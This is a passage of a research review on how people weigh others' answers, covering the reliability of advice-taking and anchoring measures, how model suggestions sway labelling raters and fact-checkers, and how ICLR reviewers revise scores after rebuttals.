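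Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) had 39 people in Basel perform the same task twice, two weeks apart, to test whether their advice taking was stable over time (*Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*). On each of 153 trials, participants bet on one of two colours after seeing a pie chart with the true odds and a video of an adviser holding up one of the colours. The adviser was consistently helpful at first, and then his intentions kept changing. The researchers measured how often people followed the advice and how they reacted to wins and losses, and fitted a mathematical model of how each person learned to trust the adviser.

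Most of these measures had an intraclass correlation below 0.5, which Karvelis and colleagues class as poor. (An intraclass correlation is like an ordinary one, but it also falls if everybody's scores shift between sessions.) The exceptions among the behavioural measures were accuracy, at 0.61, and the tendency to stick with a strategy after a win, at 0.52. The researchers then simulated people whose behaviour followed the model exactly and tried to recover their settings from the simulated choices. The recovery errors showed that measurement noise accounted for a good part of the unreliability, and practice accounted for less. Much of the remaining change had no clear cause, but the researchers think it may reflect fluctuations in people's state.

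With 39 participants, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.7, so it doesn't rule out the stability found with the BEAST. Participants also did the task under different conditions, in a brain scanner in one session and with an electroencephalogram in the other. Following the advice doesn't always show influence in this task, because when the pie chart favours the same colour as the adviser, someone who ignores him makes the same bet as someone who trusts him.

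The most negative result concerns anchoring. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, asked 78 people general-knowledge questions, 17 of which were usable, such as the average weight of a male polar bear. People first said whether the answer was above or below an anchor, which was the true value multiplied or divided by 1.8, and then gave their own estimate. On 14 of the 17 questions, high anchors produced significantly higher estimates than low ones, by 0.60 to 1.67 standard deviations. Weber and Röseler found this even though they had explained anchoring beforehand and asked participants not to let it influence them.

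They then computed each person's susceptibility in four ways. Three of the scores had a reliability of zero. The fourth score is the fraction of the distance from the anchor to the truth that a person's estimate covers, with values below 0 and above 1 cut off. Its reliability was 0.15, which means an average correlation between items of about 0.01, and it would take roughly 225 such items to reach 0.7. With 78 people, the true reliability could be as high as about 0.4, but even that would be low for a test of this length.

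Someone who habitually gives large numbers could seem to be reacting to high anchors. The design also addressed this problem. Weber and Röseler gave each person nine high anchors and nine low ones (counting an item they later dropped), so the effect of the habit largely cancelled out.

### How everyone can be susceptible without stable differences

Anchors can move people strongly without revealing who is easy to move. An average effect is easiest to detect when everyone reacts alike, and in that case there are no differences in susceptibility by which to rank people.

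Suppose 100 people each revise 20 answers, everyone's true weight on other people's answers is 0.4, and single measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. People's average weights will then vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The group average has a standard error of only 0.009, so the group is clearly swayed, but the reliability is zero because everyone has the same true weight. If true weights instead vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the group average rises to 0.022 and the reliability rises to 0.83.

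Psychologists call this the reliability paradox. They have often kept tasks for their clear average effects, which favours tasks on which people differ little. *Are we capturing individual differences?* reports further examples from retesting people on common tests of social cognition.

Reliability can also be near zero because different people follow the anchor on different items. If half the participants follow the anchor for the polar bear and ignore the one for the moon's orbit, and the other half do the opposite, their average scores are the same. Differences in knowledge might produce this pattern, but Weber and Röseler found that on most items, people who said they had guessed stayed about as close to the anchor as people who said they had estimated. They think differences in the range of plausible answers may be another reason. Most people know the average height of German women to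 within a few centimetres, but someone who forgets about Alaska might put the shortest distance between Russia and the United States, which is 4 kilometres, at thousands of kilometres.

### Why the results differ

| Evidence | Items | First answer recorded | What people saw | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unleashing the BEAST*, nine months apart | Animal pictures | Yes | One person's estimate | 0.60 |
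| Molleman and colleagues, one session | Animal pictures | Yes | Three people's estimates | 0.76 or more |
| Phillips and colleagues, one session | Age and trustworthiness of faces | Yes | Average of earlier answers | About 0.6 (calculated) |
| Madirolas and de Polavieja, one revision per question | Four facts about Switzerland | Yes | The group's answers or their mean | One pair of questions out of six |
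| Karvelis and colleagues, two weeks apart | Bets on a lottery | No | Advice of changing quality | Mostly below 0.5 |
| Weber and Röseler, one session | 17 mixed facts | No | A number without a source | 0 to 0.15 |

The higher correlations all come from experiments that recorded a first answer. This fits the earlier comparison by Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, who found reliable scores for advice taking but not for anchoring. The Zurich data also include first answers but show lower correlation, perhaps because they have only one revision per question.

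But recorded first answers and human sources usually occur together in the table, so we can't tell from it which matters more. A person who sees a peer's estimate has to decide how much to trust other people, and she may decide similarly each time. An anchor involves no such decision, and people followed it even when asked not to. The lottery task had a human adviser but no first answer, and its scores were mostly unreliable, which is slight evidence that the first answer matters more. But the scores could also be unreliable because the adviser's intentions kept changing, so no fixed level of trust would have been suitable.

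Similar items also make scores more reliable, but partly because they all draw on the same skill. Someone who knows she is bad at counting animals will move towards other people's estimates on every picture. Her score will be reliable, but it may be a poor guide to how she would respond to a colleague's view of a legal argument. The BEAST's links with other social learning tasks suggest that its scores also reflect something more general. However, *Validating the dual evolutionary foundations of political values in a US sample* did not replicate an earlier link between BEAST scores and authoritarian attitudes. This makes it less clear what the scores measure, though it doesn't make them less stable.

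A better experiment would have the same people judge the same items with and without a recorded first answer. It would tell them that a number came from a colleague on some items, and that the same number was chosen by chance on others. Repeating the experiment a few months later with new topics would separate most of the components of the weight.

For now, the most plausible reading is that people differ moderately, and in a fairly stable way, in how far they follow other people's answers after giving their own. There is no good reason to assume the same about suggestions they see before forming an opinion.

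### Raters' topics, sources and working conditions

For raters, some instability is desirable. Suppose a programmer's own information has a precision of 4 on code and 0.5 on medicine, while her colleagues' has a precision of 1 on both. By the rule p_s / (p_s + p_o), she should give their answers a weight of 0.20 on code and 0.67 on medicine. A project that measured her only on code and then treated her as resistant everywhere would put too much trust in her answers on medicine.

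People who never adjust their answers toward other people's are a problem for any reuse of weights. In the study by de Groot and colleagues, 18 of 159 participants didn't use the other person's estimate on any picture. The researchers considered these participants' data unreliable and left it out of the main analysis. BEAST scores are stable in general, but that doesn't show whether a score of exactly 0 lasts or comes from one inattentive session.

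Raters also respond to the quality of their colleagues. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes an experiment that randomly paired participants with a good or a poor adviser on general-knowledge questions. Participants gave the good adviser's advice an average weight of 0.52 and the poor adviser's 0.26. A rater's weight could therefore double when she moves to a stronger team, even if she hasn't changed. Age and culture probably won't help predict how much weight raters give to advice, since Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age among adults or of how individualistic people's culture was.

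Pay and instructions could also affect susceptibility. The BEAST pays a bonus for accuracy, so moving towards a better estimate can earn money. Other projects reward speed by paying per label, or conformity by scoring raters on agreement. Weights measured under one scheme may not hold under another, but none of these experiments tested whether they do.

Fatigue could change a rater's weight within a day. In the study of American political values, BEAST scores fell over the rounds, meaning that other people's answers swayed participants less later in the task. Tiredness could explain this, but so could growing confidence or declining interest. A project that always measures susceptibility at the end of a shift might therefore find its raters more resistant than if it measured at the start.

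Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a broader version of this concern. They define a rater's state as her current emotions, attention and ability to regulate herself while working. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, could lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. The strain could come from preference work with prompts about abuse or suicide, or from other jobs such as labelling harmful content. Raters with the same employer might then change together.

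Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions to test their hypothesis, including that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with cumulative exposure. They say they have no direct evidence of such a change among preference raters, and most of the evidence they cite about psychological strain comes from content moderation. Only a company with records of individual raters could check this prediction. Even a positive result wouldn't prove that exposure was the cause, because the mix of tasks may have changed at the same time.

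Their audit can also use cruder records. Timestamps show how long a session has lasted, and the share of distressing prompts in a recent batch gives a rough measure of exposure. Auditors would look for labels that drift during sessions or change for many raters at once after an operational change. If labels stay stable once they account for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, the hypothesis loses support.

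The hypothesis concerns which answers raters prefer, so applying it to social weights requires a further assumption. It isn't obvious which way the weights would move. A tired rater might accept a colleague's label to avoid rereading two long answers, or keep her own because that is even quicker. *Test-retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* provides some indirect evidence that a person's current state matters. Participants repeated reward-learning tasks after five weeks, and measures of how each person learned were mostly unreliable, although simulations indicated that the procedure could have detected high reliability. Changes in stress and happiness explained part of the variation. A project could check for a similar effect by recording time on task and recent workload with each revision.

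### Reusing a weight

The safest course is to treat a weight as an estimate for one topic and one period. If a project has to apply it elsewhere, it can discount the rater's difference from the average:

expected weight = average on the new topic + ρ·(her weight − average on the old topic)

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between raters' true weights on the two topics, and weights are assumed to vary equally on both. Suppose the average weight is 0.35 on both topics and a rater's well-measured weight on the old topic is 0.10. With the rough guess of 0.44 for ρ, her expected weight on the new topic is 0.24. If ρ is zero, every rater's expected weight on the new topic is the average, 0.35. A project can estimate ρ by measuring some of its own raters on both topics.

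A fixed cutoff would not carry over well. With a cutoff of 0.30, the average participant in the experiment by Molleman and colleagues would count as resistant when the other estimates formed a distant cluster (0.28) but not when they agreed closely (0.42). *Stable Across Time and Targets?* found a similar problem with a test of how accurately people read emotions. People largely kept their rank on a second set of items, with a correlation of 0.69, but absolute agreement was only 0.52 because scores were higher the second time. Projects should therefore compare raters with others who saw the same items under the same conditions.

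It is harder to say how often to measure susceptibility again, because the nine-month correlation doesn't show when people changed. It would be sensible to repeat a small measurement every few months, and whenever the pay, instructions, team or display changes. The measurement items should appear at random points in a shift, so that differences in fatigue aren't mistaken for differences between raters.

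Measuring a separate weight for every topic would take a lot of labeling. With 20 contradicted labels per topic, five topics, four measurements a year and one contradiction for every four labels, each rater would have to give 1,600 first answers a year. Most projects would do better to measure separate weights only on the topics with the most work.

Before using any weights, a project can split each rater's contradicted items into two random halves, score susceptibility on each half, and correlate the two scores across raters. If the correlation is near zero with a reasonable number of items, raters should count equally, because unreliable weights discard information at random. For example, if a project gives 50 of 100 equally good raters full weight and the other 50 a quarter of that, and their errors are independent, the weighted average is only as precise as a plain average of about 74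 raters.

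## What happens when raters see a model's suggestion

Calculating a rater's social weight requires an answer given before the rater sees anyone else's. Many labelling projects never record one, because they show raters a model's or colleague's label first. Recent experiments suggest that such suggestions can change raters' labels substantially, including towards a model's mistakes. Most of these experiments compare groups, so they don't measure how far any one rater follows suggestions. A project can still estimate this for each rater by choosing at random which answer to suggest.

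### Where raters meet another answer

In the most direct case, the form is pre-filled with a model's label, which the rater accepts or changes. In other projects, raters see a model's critique of an output, or a verdict such as "inaccurate", above an empty form. Raters may also see colleagues' labels. A second rater may check a label with the first rater's choice in view, which survey researchers call dependent verification. An adjudicator sees two conflicting labels and decides between them. Raters may also label alone, then compare notes and revise.

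| Step | What the rater sees before answering | First answer on record? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled label | The model's label | No |
| Model critique or verdict | An argument, a judgment or both | Only if she has to label before it appears |
| Checking a colleague's label | That label | No |
| Adjudication | Conflicting labels | From the colleagues, but not from the adjudicator |
| Discussion after separate labelling | Only the item | Yes, if the software doesn't overwrite it |

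Adjudication is easy to misread. The record contains independent answers, but the raters who gave them don't revise them, and the adjudicator makes the final decision without having first answered independently.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how they built preference data for a family of reward models. Before an annotator judged a pair of responses, language models had classified the task, estimated how objective and controversial the choice was, listed the qualities of a good response and written a guideline for judging that pair. If the pair had an objective answer, a model had often marked the responses correct or incorrect too. Annotators could consult search engines and other models but weren't allowed to rely entirely on models. Liu and colleagues call the result human annotation, which is fair in the sense that people were responsible for the labels,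 but the labels don't record what a person thought before reading a model's view.

This makes it harder to say how good the labels are. When people without language-model tools relabelled the same pairs, they matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. A combination of language models, human curation and retrieved human-labelled examples matched 93% and 84%. The original annotators had worked with models' guidelines, so the comparison may favour methods that use models. But the annotators clearly didn't just copy the models, because models working alone matched only 75% and 63%.

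### How far suggestions move labels

Measuring the shift requires a comparison group that works without suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included one in its experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, people tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination with any of 20 themes that applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group saw no suggestions. Others saw the themes that OpenAI's GPT-4 had chosen, shown as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

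The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, depending on the display. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the form highlighted the themes. People who use agreement as a sign of quality would therefore conclude that the suggestions had improved the labels.

The suggestions may have improved some of the raters' answers. The themes have no answer key, and someone with 20 to consider can easily overlook one until it is suggested. But the suggestions also changed which motives the speakers appeared to have. The majority of unassisted raters found "Basing decisions on data" to be a motive in 4 excerpts, while raters who had seen GPT-4's list found it in 19.

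The suggestions also made the model look better, because evaluating a model on labels it has influenced partly compares the model with itself. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses themes or adds superfluous ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both calculations. Llama, an open model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions had influenced the labels.

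GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because of an extra question about whether the suggestions had helped. People who saw suggestions felt more confident, but how often they failed simple checks of understanding didn't change significantly.

### Following wrong verdicts

When a task has right answers, researchers can separate useful influence from harmful influence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers whether sentences from a Google chatbot were factually accurate, and compared their ratings with the majority judgment of three trained fact-checkers. An AI assistant had searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and given a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers divided the crowdworkers into ten groups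 of about 72 people. One group worked without the assistant, and the others saw different parts of its output.

The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant got 60.5% of them right and was less accurate than people working alone.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
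| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other numbers in its row and the assistant's accuracy. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts did best when the assistant was right, but worse than chance when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence improved when the assistant was right and did not get worse when it was wrong.

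Jain and colleagues define under-reliance as a rater answering wrongly when the assistant is right, and over-reliance as assisted raters making more errors than unassisted raters on the items the assistant gets wrong. They found significant over-reliance when the assistant gave reasoning or a confidence level with its verdict, but not when it gave the verdict alone. A fluent argument for a false conclusion may persuade a rater, while a bare verdict gives her little reason to abandon her own view. Presenting arguments for both answers avoided over-reliance but didn't help raters, perhaps because they ignored so much text.

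Neither on-screen warnings that the output could be misleading nor a bonus of an hour's pay for raters who reached 80% accuracy prevented over-reliance. Practice had a larger effect. In a later round, raters working alone were right about 74.1% of these sentences. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with confidence levels reduced their accuracy to 70.0%, so a weak assistant's verdicts could reduce accuracy more as raters became more skilled.

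*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a wider range of tasks, using 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. The questions included whether an assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Some raters worked alone. Others chose from up to three candidate answers by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. To try to reduce deference, the researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence. Another group completed subtasks set by Google's Gemini, which had already filled in the parts it was confident about.

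The researchers combined three raters' answers to each question by plurality vote. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. These small changes are the net result of larger ones in opposite directions. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks.

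The raters' overall accuracy can still rise. Out of 1,000 questions, Gemini answers about 634 correctly. On these, subtasks raise the raters' accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, which adds 73 correct answers. On the other 366, subtasks lower it by 14.4 points, which removes 53. The raters gain 20 correct answers on balance, but the 53 they lose are on questions where they would have corrected the model.

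Assistance also made the raters' errors overlap more with the model's. If Sonnet and the unassisted raters made errors independently, both would be wrong on 13% of questions. They were both wrong on 22%. When raters saw candidate answers, the expected share was still about 13%, but the actual share rose to 28%. Three such raters provide less of a check on the model than three people who never saw its answers.

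One preference pair shows how this can happen. A user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and one of two nearly identical replies ended by asking whether the effects resembled those in a film the user had watched. The user and all three unassisted raters preferred that reply. Sonnet's rationale called the film question out of place, and all three raters who read it chose the other reply, as did all three who saw Gemini's subtasks. The criticism was reasonable given what the raters knew, since they couldn't see the earlier conversation, but it replaced their judgment with one the user didn't share.

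Raters can follow a suggestion without being confident that it's right. In another case, a trading program disclosed in a report that insider tips had influenced its decision. Unassisted raters correctly said the report wasn't deceptive, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates all said it was deceptive, with confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%.

This experiment is weaker evidence of causation than the fact-checking one. Shi and colleagues recruited raters for each condition in separate batches, and their records don't establish random assignment. They also compared raters with the model's standalone answers, which sometimes differed from what the raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted, which may help explain the drop of 26 percentage points with candidate answers on one of them. Still,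 the two experiments had results in the same direction despite using different tasks and models.

The answer form can also distort such comparisons. On one dataset, the software initially rejected 25.8% of unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It rejected only 0.08% of answers from the subtask condition, where the form constrained what people could enter. Most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset disappeared once the researchers fixed the formatting problem.

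### Which raters catch a model's errors

*Bias in the Loop* looks at differences between people. Its 2,784 participants each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures but presented each one as "according to the AI". The first three were either all right or all wrong, by random assignment. Only the remaining seven counted toward the scores, and four of those were wrong.

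The researchers measured undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions a participant accepts, separately from overcorrection, the share of right suggestions a participant rejects. They also randomised whether participants who rejected a suggested figure had to enter the correct one. This extra work made people accept more wrong figures and reject fewer right ones. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a noticeable difference.

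Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who hadn't taken the survey behaved much like those who viewed AI favourably, so an ordinary pool of crowdworkers may tend to accept too many suggestions.

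This evidence alone doesn't justify recruiting sceptics, because their advantage depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Suppose a sceptic is 10 percentage points more likely to reject any suggestion. She gains 10 points of accuracy on each of the four tables where the suggestion is wrong and loses 10 on each of the three where it is right, so her average accuracy rises by 1.4 points. If nine suggestions in ten were right, the same tendency would lower it by 8 points.

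The scores also don't separate deference to the suggestion from not knowing the reporting rules. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules. Someone who doesn't know the rules might have made the same mistake without a suggestion. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to deference.

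### Measuring influence without a first answer

A project can't compute a rater's social weight unless it records her answer before she sees the model's suggestion. If she sees "A is better" and submits A, she may have followed the suggestion or held that view anyway. Counting how often she agrees with the model doesn't show which happened, since good raters often agree with good models. If a rater and a model are each right on 90% of two-way choices and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of the choices even if she never looks at the model's answer.

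The solution is to randomise the suggestion. For each pair of outputs, the software tosses a coin to decide whether to suggest A or B. Then

susceptibility = P(A when A is suggested) − P(A when B is suggested)

The coin toss makes the two sets of pairs alike on average, both in quality and in what the rater would have said alone, so only the suggestion can produce a systematic difference. Suppose she chooses A on 70 of 100 pairs when the form suggests A, and on 50 of 100 when it suggests B. Her susceptibility is 0.20, with a standard error of

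√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.068

The 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.33, so 200 labels are enough to be fairly sure that suggestions sway her, but not to estimate precisely how much.

If suggestions never push her towards the opposite answer, a score of 0.20 means that the suggestion determines her label on 20% of pairs. Out of 100 pairs, she would choose A on 50 and B on 30 regardless of the suggestion, and follow the suggestion on the other 20. A rater who tends to contradict suggestions gets a negative score. Habitually choosing the response on the left doesn't affect the score on average, because it raises or lowers both percentages equally.

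Inattention affects the score. A rater who submits every pre-filled form unchanged has a susceptibility of 1, although the same habit would give her a social weight of 0.

The true spread between raters is again unknown. If it were 0.15, as assumed earlier for switching rates after a first answer, 200 labels per rater would give a reliability of 0.83, and 40 labels 0.49. These figures may be too optimistic, because such a suggestion resembles an anchor, and susceptibility to anchors was barely consistent.

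Randomising suggestions makes half of them wrong on pairs with a clear answer, so labels from these pairs shouldn't go into the training data without a correction. Raters may also notice the bad advice and stop following it, and the measurement would then be a poor guide to their normal work. Randomising only a small share of pairs is safer. If a model's suggestions are right 90% of the time and the project randomises one pair in ten, raters still see right suggestions 86% of the time. Another option is to take pairs on which two models disagree and show one model's choice at random. Every suggestion is then one that a model actually made, but the result applies only to pairs on which the models disagree.

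*Bias in the Loop* came close to this design in its first three tables. Each participant saw either three right figures or three wrong ones, so comparing the two groups' answers would give the participants' average susceptibility but not each person's. The researchers used these tables only to shape first impressions and left them out of the performance scores.

A project can also recover a rater's own first answer by asking for a label before showing the suggestion. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether this preserves human corrections, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it can reduce over-reliance. But if committing to an answer makes people harder to sway, a weight measured this way will understate how much the same people follow pre-filled labels. Randomising the suggestions measures influence under the raters' normal working conditions.

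### Scoring right and wrong suggestions separately

Following a suggestion is a fault only when the suggestion is wrong. Suppose a rater is right with probability b on her own, a model is right with probability p, and she copies it on a randomly chosen share s of items. Her accuracy changes by

s·(p − b)

With b = 0.75 and s = 0.20, copying a model that is right 90% of the time raises a rater's accuracy by 3 percentage points, and copying one that is right 60% of the time lowers it by 3. High susceptibility can therefore improve her labels. But the labels she copies add nothing to what the project already had from the model, so her contribution still depends on the items where she doesn't copy.

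A good rater follows right suggestions more often than wrong ones. To measure this, a project needs items with known answers and three conditions in random order: a right suggestion, a wrong one and none. It can then compute two scores:

mistakes repaired = (accuracy with right suggestions − accuracy alone) / (1 − accuracy alone)

correct answers lost = (accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong suggestions) / accuracy alone

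Raters under-rely on suggestions if they correct few of their mistakes when shown right ones, and over-rely if they abandon many correct answers when shown wrong ones. Suppose two raters are each right 75% of the time alone. The first is right 90% of the time with right suggestions and 60% with wrong ones, while the second is right 80% and 50% of the time. Both have a susceptibility of 0.30, but the first corrects 60% of her mistakes and loses 20% of her correct answers, while the second corrects 20% and loses 33%. If four suggestions in five are right, the first rater's accuracy rises by 9 percentage points and the second's falls by 1.

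The same scores can be calculated for groups in the two experiments that had unassisted raters and known answers. The AI tended to make errors on items that were also harder for people, so unassisted accuracy has to be measured on the same items as assisted accuracy.

| Help | Mistakes repaired when the AI was right | Correct answers lost when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 28% | none |
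| The same, with reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | 51% | 27% |
| Candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 31% | 44% |
| Subtasks, mostly pre-filled (Shi and colleagues) | 51% | 40% |

The tasks differ, and Shi and colleagues scored three-person votes instead of individual answers, so small differences between the experiments mean little. Still, people who saw the fact-checker's reasoning could partly tell its good verdicts from its bad ones. People who saw candidate answers changed a larger share of their correct answers to wrong ones than of their wrong answers to correct ones.

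These scores are very noisy for individual raters. With 50 items in each condition, the second rater's 33% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Her 20% has a standard error of about 30 points, because she makes few mistakes that a suggestion could correct. A project can learn which display to use from a modest number of labels per person, but it needs far more to decide which raters to trust.

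When a label records the rater's own taste, no suggestion is right or wrong, so the project can measure only her overall susceptibility. A suggestion that changes such a label has usually distorted it, unless it helped her notice something she had missed. If raters are instead asked what most users prefer, and a survey supplies the correct answers, both scores apply again.

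## How scientific reviewers revise their scores

Labelling projects seldom store a first and a revised answer from the same person, but scientific conferences collect thousands of such pairs. Reviewers score a submission alone, read what the authors and the other reviewers have written, and may then change their score. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, publishes nearly all of these scores and comments. If revisions reveal who is easily swayed, the pattern should be visible in ICLR's records.

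*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual sequence, using the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as its example. Several reviewers first score a paper and comment on it independently. The paper's authors then read the reviews and write a reply, called a rebuttal, for which ICML allowed 12 days. Next, the reviewers read the rebuttal and each other's reviews, discuss the paper and update their scores. An area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, manages the discussion and then decides on the paper with the heads of the conference. At ICLR, reviews become public as soon as the first round ends, so reviewers can see each other's scores before any rebuttal arrives.

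### Which scores change

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) compares first and final scores on papers that remained under review until a decision. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2023, 77% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. Almost all the changes were increases. In 2025, reviewers raised 30% of scores and lowered 1.5%. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), who archived the 2024 and 2025 scores before the website overwrote them, report in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* that 81% were unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Their figures are higher because they include withdrawn papers, which reviewers probably had little reason to revisit.

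Low outliers rose most. The table sorts the 2025 scores by how far each lay from the average of the paper's other first scores.

| First score compared with the others' average | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 points below | 51% | 0.6% |
| About 2 below | 43% | 0.5% |
| About 1 below | 40% | 0.8% |
| Level | 35% | 1.1% |
| About 1 above | 22% | 1.6% |
| About 2 above | 10% | 2.7% |
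| At least 2.5 above | 1.5% | 5.1% |

Movement towards the group may explain only part of this pattern. Reviewers also raised 35% of the scores that already agreed with the others, and 22% of the scores that were about a point above the others, which took them further away. If 35% of the lowest scores would have risen without any gap, the gap accounts for only 16 of the 51 percentage points. That split is a guess, because authors may aim their reply mostly at the harshest review, and an unusually low score is more likely to rest on a mistake that the reviewer later corrects.

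Kargaran and colleagues measure how far reviewers converge by averaging the gaps between every pair of scores on a paper. For scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8, the average gap is 2.5 points, and if the lowest reviewer moves up to 6, it drops to 1. Across all papers, the average gap fell by 10% in 2024 and 9% in 2025, to about 1.3 points. It fell by 48% for the 2025 papers chosen for a talk and only 1% for withdrawn ones. Kargaran and colleagues call this co-reviewer influence, but they acknowledge that they have no control group of reviewers who couldn't see the other reviews. The average gap would shrink just as much if the paper's authors, rather than the other reviewers, had persuaded the lowest reviewer.

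Another way to measure agreement is to correlate two reviews of the same paper. In 2025 this correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.33 between the first and final scores. It equals

variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance among one paper's reviews)

so it can rise because the reviewers of each paper move closer together or because papers move further apart. The variance among a paper's reviews fell by about 15%, from 2.12 to 1.81, while the variance between papers more than doubled, from 0.37 to 0.90. Most of the new agreement therefore comes from some papers rising well above the rest, and these are nearly all papers that the conference went on to accept. Nobody can tell from the scores whether reviewers raised them before the decision was clear or because it already was.

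Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated what would happen if reviewers converged without learning anything. They gave each score a final value drawn from real reviews that had started at the same score and a similar distance from the other reviewers' scores. In 2025, simulated agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three fifths of the real increase. The simulated changes replaced 19% of the top-scoring list in 2024 and 21% in 2025, compared with 23% and 26% for the real changes. They also made the list worse, with the share of selected papers that belonged there, judged by what many independent reviewers would have in common, falling from 61% to 58% in 2025.

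The simulation shows that reviewers can agree much more without being any more accurate. It doesn't show that ICLR's revisions do harm, because real rebuttals contain information that the simulation leaves out. Data from real reviews also suggest that revisions add little accuracy. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees, and the committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before the rebuttal and discussion and 0.586 afterwards. If reviewers had learned a lot about the papers, the two committees' scores should have moved noticeably closer, although some authors put more effort into one committee's rebuttal than the other's, which would have made the scores differ more.

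### The other reviewers or the authors' reply

Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, tried to separate the influence of other reviewers' scores from that of the authors' reply. They used reviews from the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where reviewers kept 3,377 of 3,870 scores, raised 245 and lowered 248. A simple model predicted whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep her score, using all the reviewers' scores and properties of the reply, such as how polite, specific and convincing it sounded. The best predictor by far was the gap between her score and the other reviewers' average. On a measure of accuracy where always guessing "keep" gets 0.30, the model reached 0.53 using only scores, 0.34 using only the reply, and 0.54 using both.

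Gao and colleagues call this peer pressure and conclude that conformity is the main bias in the process. Their results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. The gap would predict changes even if reviewers ignored each other, because extreme scores tend to regress to the mean and outliers are more likely to have misread the paper. The comparison also puts the rebuttal at a disadvantage, because it measures politeness and specificity, which are poor proxies for whether the authors were right.

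Reviewers rarely change their scores when authors don't submit a rebuttal, even though they can still see the other scores. This seems to contradict the peer-pressure account. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) found that reviewers revised only 2.82% of the 3,089 reviews to which authors didn't reply. Arbuzov and colleagues cite figures for ICLR 2024 and 2025, where reviewers raised 2.7% of scores without a reply and 27% with one. But authors tend not to reply when their paper has little chance of acceptance, and reviewers then have little reason to reconsider. Reviewers may also need a rebuttal to prompt them to change a score, and then look to the other scores to decide how far to change it.

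At the meeting Gao and colleagues studied, reviewers lowered scores as often as they raised them, while at ICLR 2025 they raised about twenty scores for every one they lowered. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) found that the average change was less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. Differences in the review process seem a more likely explanation for this variation than differences in reviewers' characters. At ICLR, for example, authors can revise the paper and argue their case for about three weeks.

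### Experiments with reviewers

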